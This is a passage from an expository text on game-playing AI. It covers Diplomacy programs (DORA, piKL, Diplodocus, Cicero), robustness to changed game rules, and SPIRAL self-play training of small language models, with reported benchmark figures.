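| DORA from the second run | DORA | 3.2% |

An outsider playing against six copies of DORA had almost no chance of doing well, even if it was trained by the same method. But a single DORA among programs that played more like people scored slightly less than an equal share. The likely reason is that separate training runs settled on different equilibria, as the two programs did in the corridor. Self-play had worked for Pluribus in six-player poker, but poker offers few chances to cooperate.

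### Staying close to human play

If the problem is a clash of conventions, a program should do better if it expects people to behave like people. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, developed a method for this called piKL. It starts with a policy trained to imitate people, then searches for better moves while penalizing departures from that policy. The penalty has the same form as DeepNash's, with the human-trained policy as the reference and a constant λ that sets its strength. If the values of the actions stay fixed, the best policy is

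π(a) ∝ h(a) · e^(Q(a)/λ)

where π(a) is the probability the player gives to action a, h(a) is its probability under the human-trained policy, and Q(a) is its expected reward. Suppose people support an ally's attack 90% of the time and make an attack of their own 10% of the time, and the search finds that their own attack is worth 0.05 more. With λ at 0.1, its probability rises only from 10% to 15%. With λ at 0.01, it rises to 94%. At that setting, an equally good order that people give once in 10,000 times would still get only about 1.5%.

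The program applies the penalty to its predictions of the other players' moves as well as to its own choices. It gives a low value to a plan that depends on a strange supporting move by an ally, because it predicts that the ally is unlikely to make that move.

In Diplomacy, search with a weak penalty played better and predicted human moves more accurately than the same search without the penalty. With a stronger penalty (λ = 0.1), the search predicted human moves about as well as imitation alone did, and scored 1.4 times as much. DORA predicted only 29.1% of human orders. Jacob and colleagues found a similar effect in chess, where a search that stayed close to the first Maia model's policy correctly predicted 54.3% of moves by players rated around 1900, compared with 53.2% for Maia alone. This suggests that the search captured some of the looking ahead that people do.

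piKL at first used the penalty only to choose moves during play, with a value function trained on human games. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, brought it into self-play. Their program, Diplodocus, trained among simulated players with different values of λ, from close imitators of people to players who mostly pursued their own reward. When it chose its own moves, it used a low value. It could therefore expect human-like behavior from others without having to copy human mistakes.

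The researchers compared Diplodocus with programs that used human data in other ways. All of them played in a mixed group of programs, and some also played in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Each tournament game had one program and six people, who didn't know which player was the program.

| Program | Use of human games | Score among programs | Score among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | None | 13% | 13% |
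| DNVI | As a starting point for self-play | 15% | – |
| BRBot | To train an imitator, which it learned to beat | 18% | 23% |
| Diplodocus-High | Penalty throughout self-play | 28% | 27% |
| Diplodocus-Low | Same, with a wider range of λ | 29% | 26% |

Starting DNVI from human play helped little, because self-play then drifted away from human conventions. AlphaStar's penalty for departing from human play mainly kept a range of strategies in practice. In Diplomacy, such a penalty also keeps the program compatible with the people it has to work with.

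BRBot learned to exploit its imitator's blunders, including some that people seldom make. In games with people, its average score was too close to those of the two Diplodocus versions to establish a difference, since each average had a standard error of 4 percentage points. The Diplodocus versions were clearly better than DORA and ranked first and third by Elo among the 43 participants with at least five games. The tournament was too small to show that they were better than the best human players.

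### What Cicero added

In full Diplomacy, players negotiate in private before each turn and are free to break their promises. A program that learned to communicate only through self-play would almost certainly not learn English. Cicero, which Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues describe in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, therefore used a language model trained on nearly 13 million messages from human games.

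Cicero first used piKL to predict what the other players would do, given the board and the conversation so far. It then chose a plan for itself and a plausible move for the player it was talking to, and the language model wrote a message to fit both. For example, if Cicero planned to enter Bulgaria with Italy's support, the language model might write a message asking Italy for that support. Other software filtered out messages that were nonsensical or gave away too much. Cicero updated its predictions whenever it sent or received a message, but piKL gave a promised move a lower probability if it would harm the player who promised it.

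Expert players judged the language model's unfiltered messages in 126 situations. When the model was given only the conversation, 62% of its messages fitted the position on the board. When it was also given the board position and a plan, 87% did, and the share of especially good messages rose from 21% to 37%.

In 2022 Cicero played 40 anonymous games in an online league and had an average score of 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 human opponents. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. The league allowed only five minutes of negotiation per turn, which may have made Cicero's occasional contradictions less noticeable. Cicero also chose its messages for the current turn, without considering how they might affect a relationship later in the game.

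### Changed maps and rules

A program that learns from a simulator learns to play by that simulator's rules, and its best moves can become losing ones if the rules change. In the earlier game of taking one or two stones from a pile, the trained program left a multiple of three whenever it could. If a new rule lets players take up to three stones, the program should leave multiples of four instead. Without retraining, it would still take two stones from a pile of five and leave three, and the opponent would take all three and win.

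Search reduces this problem if someone updates the simulator, because the program then tries out moves under the new rules. In the stones game, a search two moves deep would find the mistake. In a longer game, the search has to stop before the game ends and rely on a value function learned under the old rules. *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes* addresses this mismatch and finds that fairly simple changes to AlphaZero's method can help.

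AlphaStar played without search. DeepMind tested it online on the four maps that were still in use and did not retrain it, so its Grandmaster ratings are no evidence of how it would play on a new map. OpenAI had to keep adapting OpenAI Five as Dota 2 changed.

Designers can also prepare a program for changes by varying its training. Wu varied the board size and some of the rules in KataGo's training games, and training in varied kitchens helped with *Overcooked*. But such training prepares a program only for the kinds of change its designers thought to include.

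### From games to other reasoning tasks

Language models allow a broader test of whether what a program learns in self-play carries over to other tasks. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) had small language models play tic-tac-toe, Kuhn's three-card poker and a simple negotiation game against themselves. The models wrote out their reasoning before each move and learned from wins and losses by policy gradients. The researchers then tested them on eight sets of questions, mostly in mathematics and science.

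One copy of the model played both sides, which made it harder to tell whether it won through good play or because its role had an advantage. In Kuhn poker, for example, acting first is a disadvantage. The training procedure therefore kept a separate running average of the reward for each role in each game, and reinforced play that did better than that average. Without this correction, the model gradually stopped writing out its reasoning after about 200 training steps.

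The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B-Base, a model that had not yet been trained to follow instructions. For comparison, the researchers also trained it to imitate games played by a larger model.

| Additional training | Average score on the eight tests |
|---|---|
| None | 34.0% |
| Imitation, Kuhn poker only | 37.4% |
| Imitation, all three games | 39.7% |
| Self-play, Kuhn poker only | 43.4% |
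| Self-play, all three games | 44.5% |

Self-play produced a larger gain than imitation, and nearly all of that gain came from a three-card poker game. Liu and colleagues found that some habits from the model's play, such as working through cases and calculating expected values, also appeared in its solutions to mathematics problems. But a base model may also improve simply because reinforcement learning teaches it to reason step by step and finish with a clear answer. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions, gained only 2.0 points. Training against fixed opponents worked less well than self-play, which suggests that having an improving opponent helped. The models were small, so the results don't show how much the strongest current models would gain.
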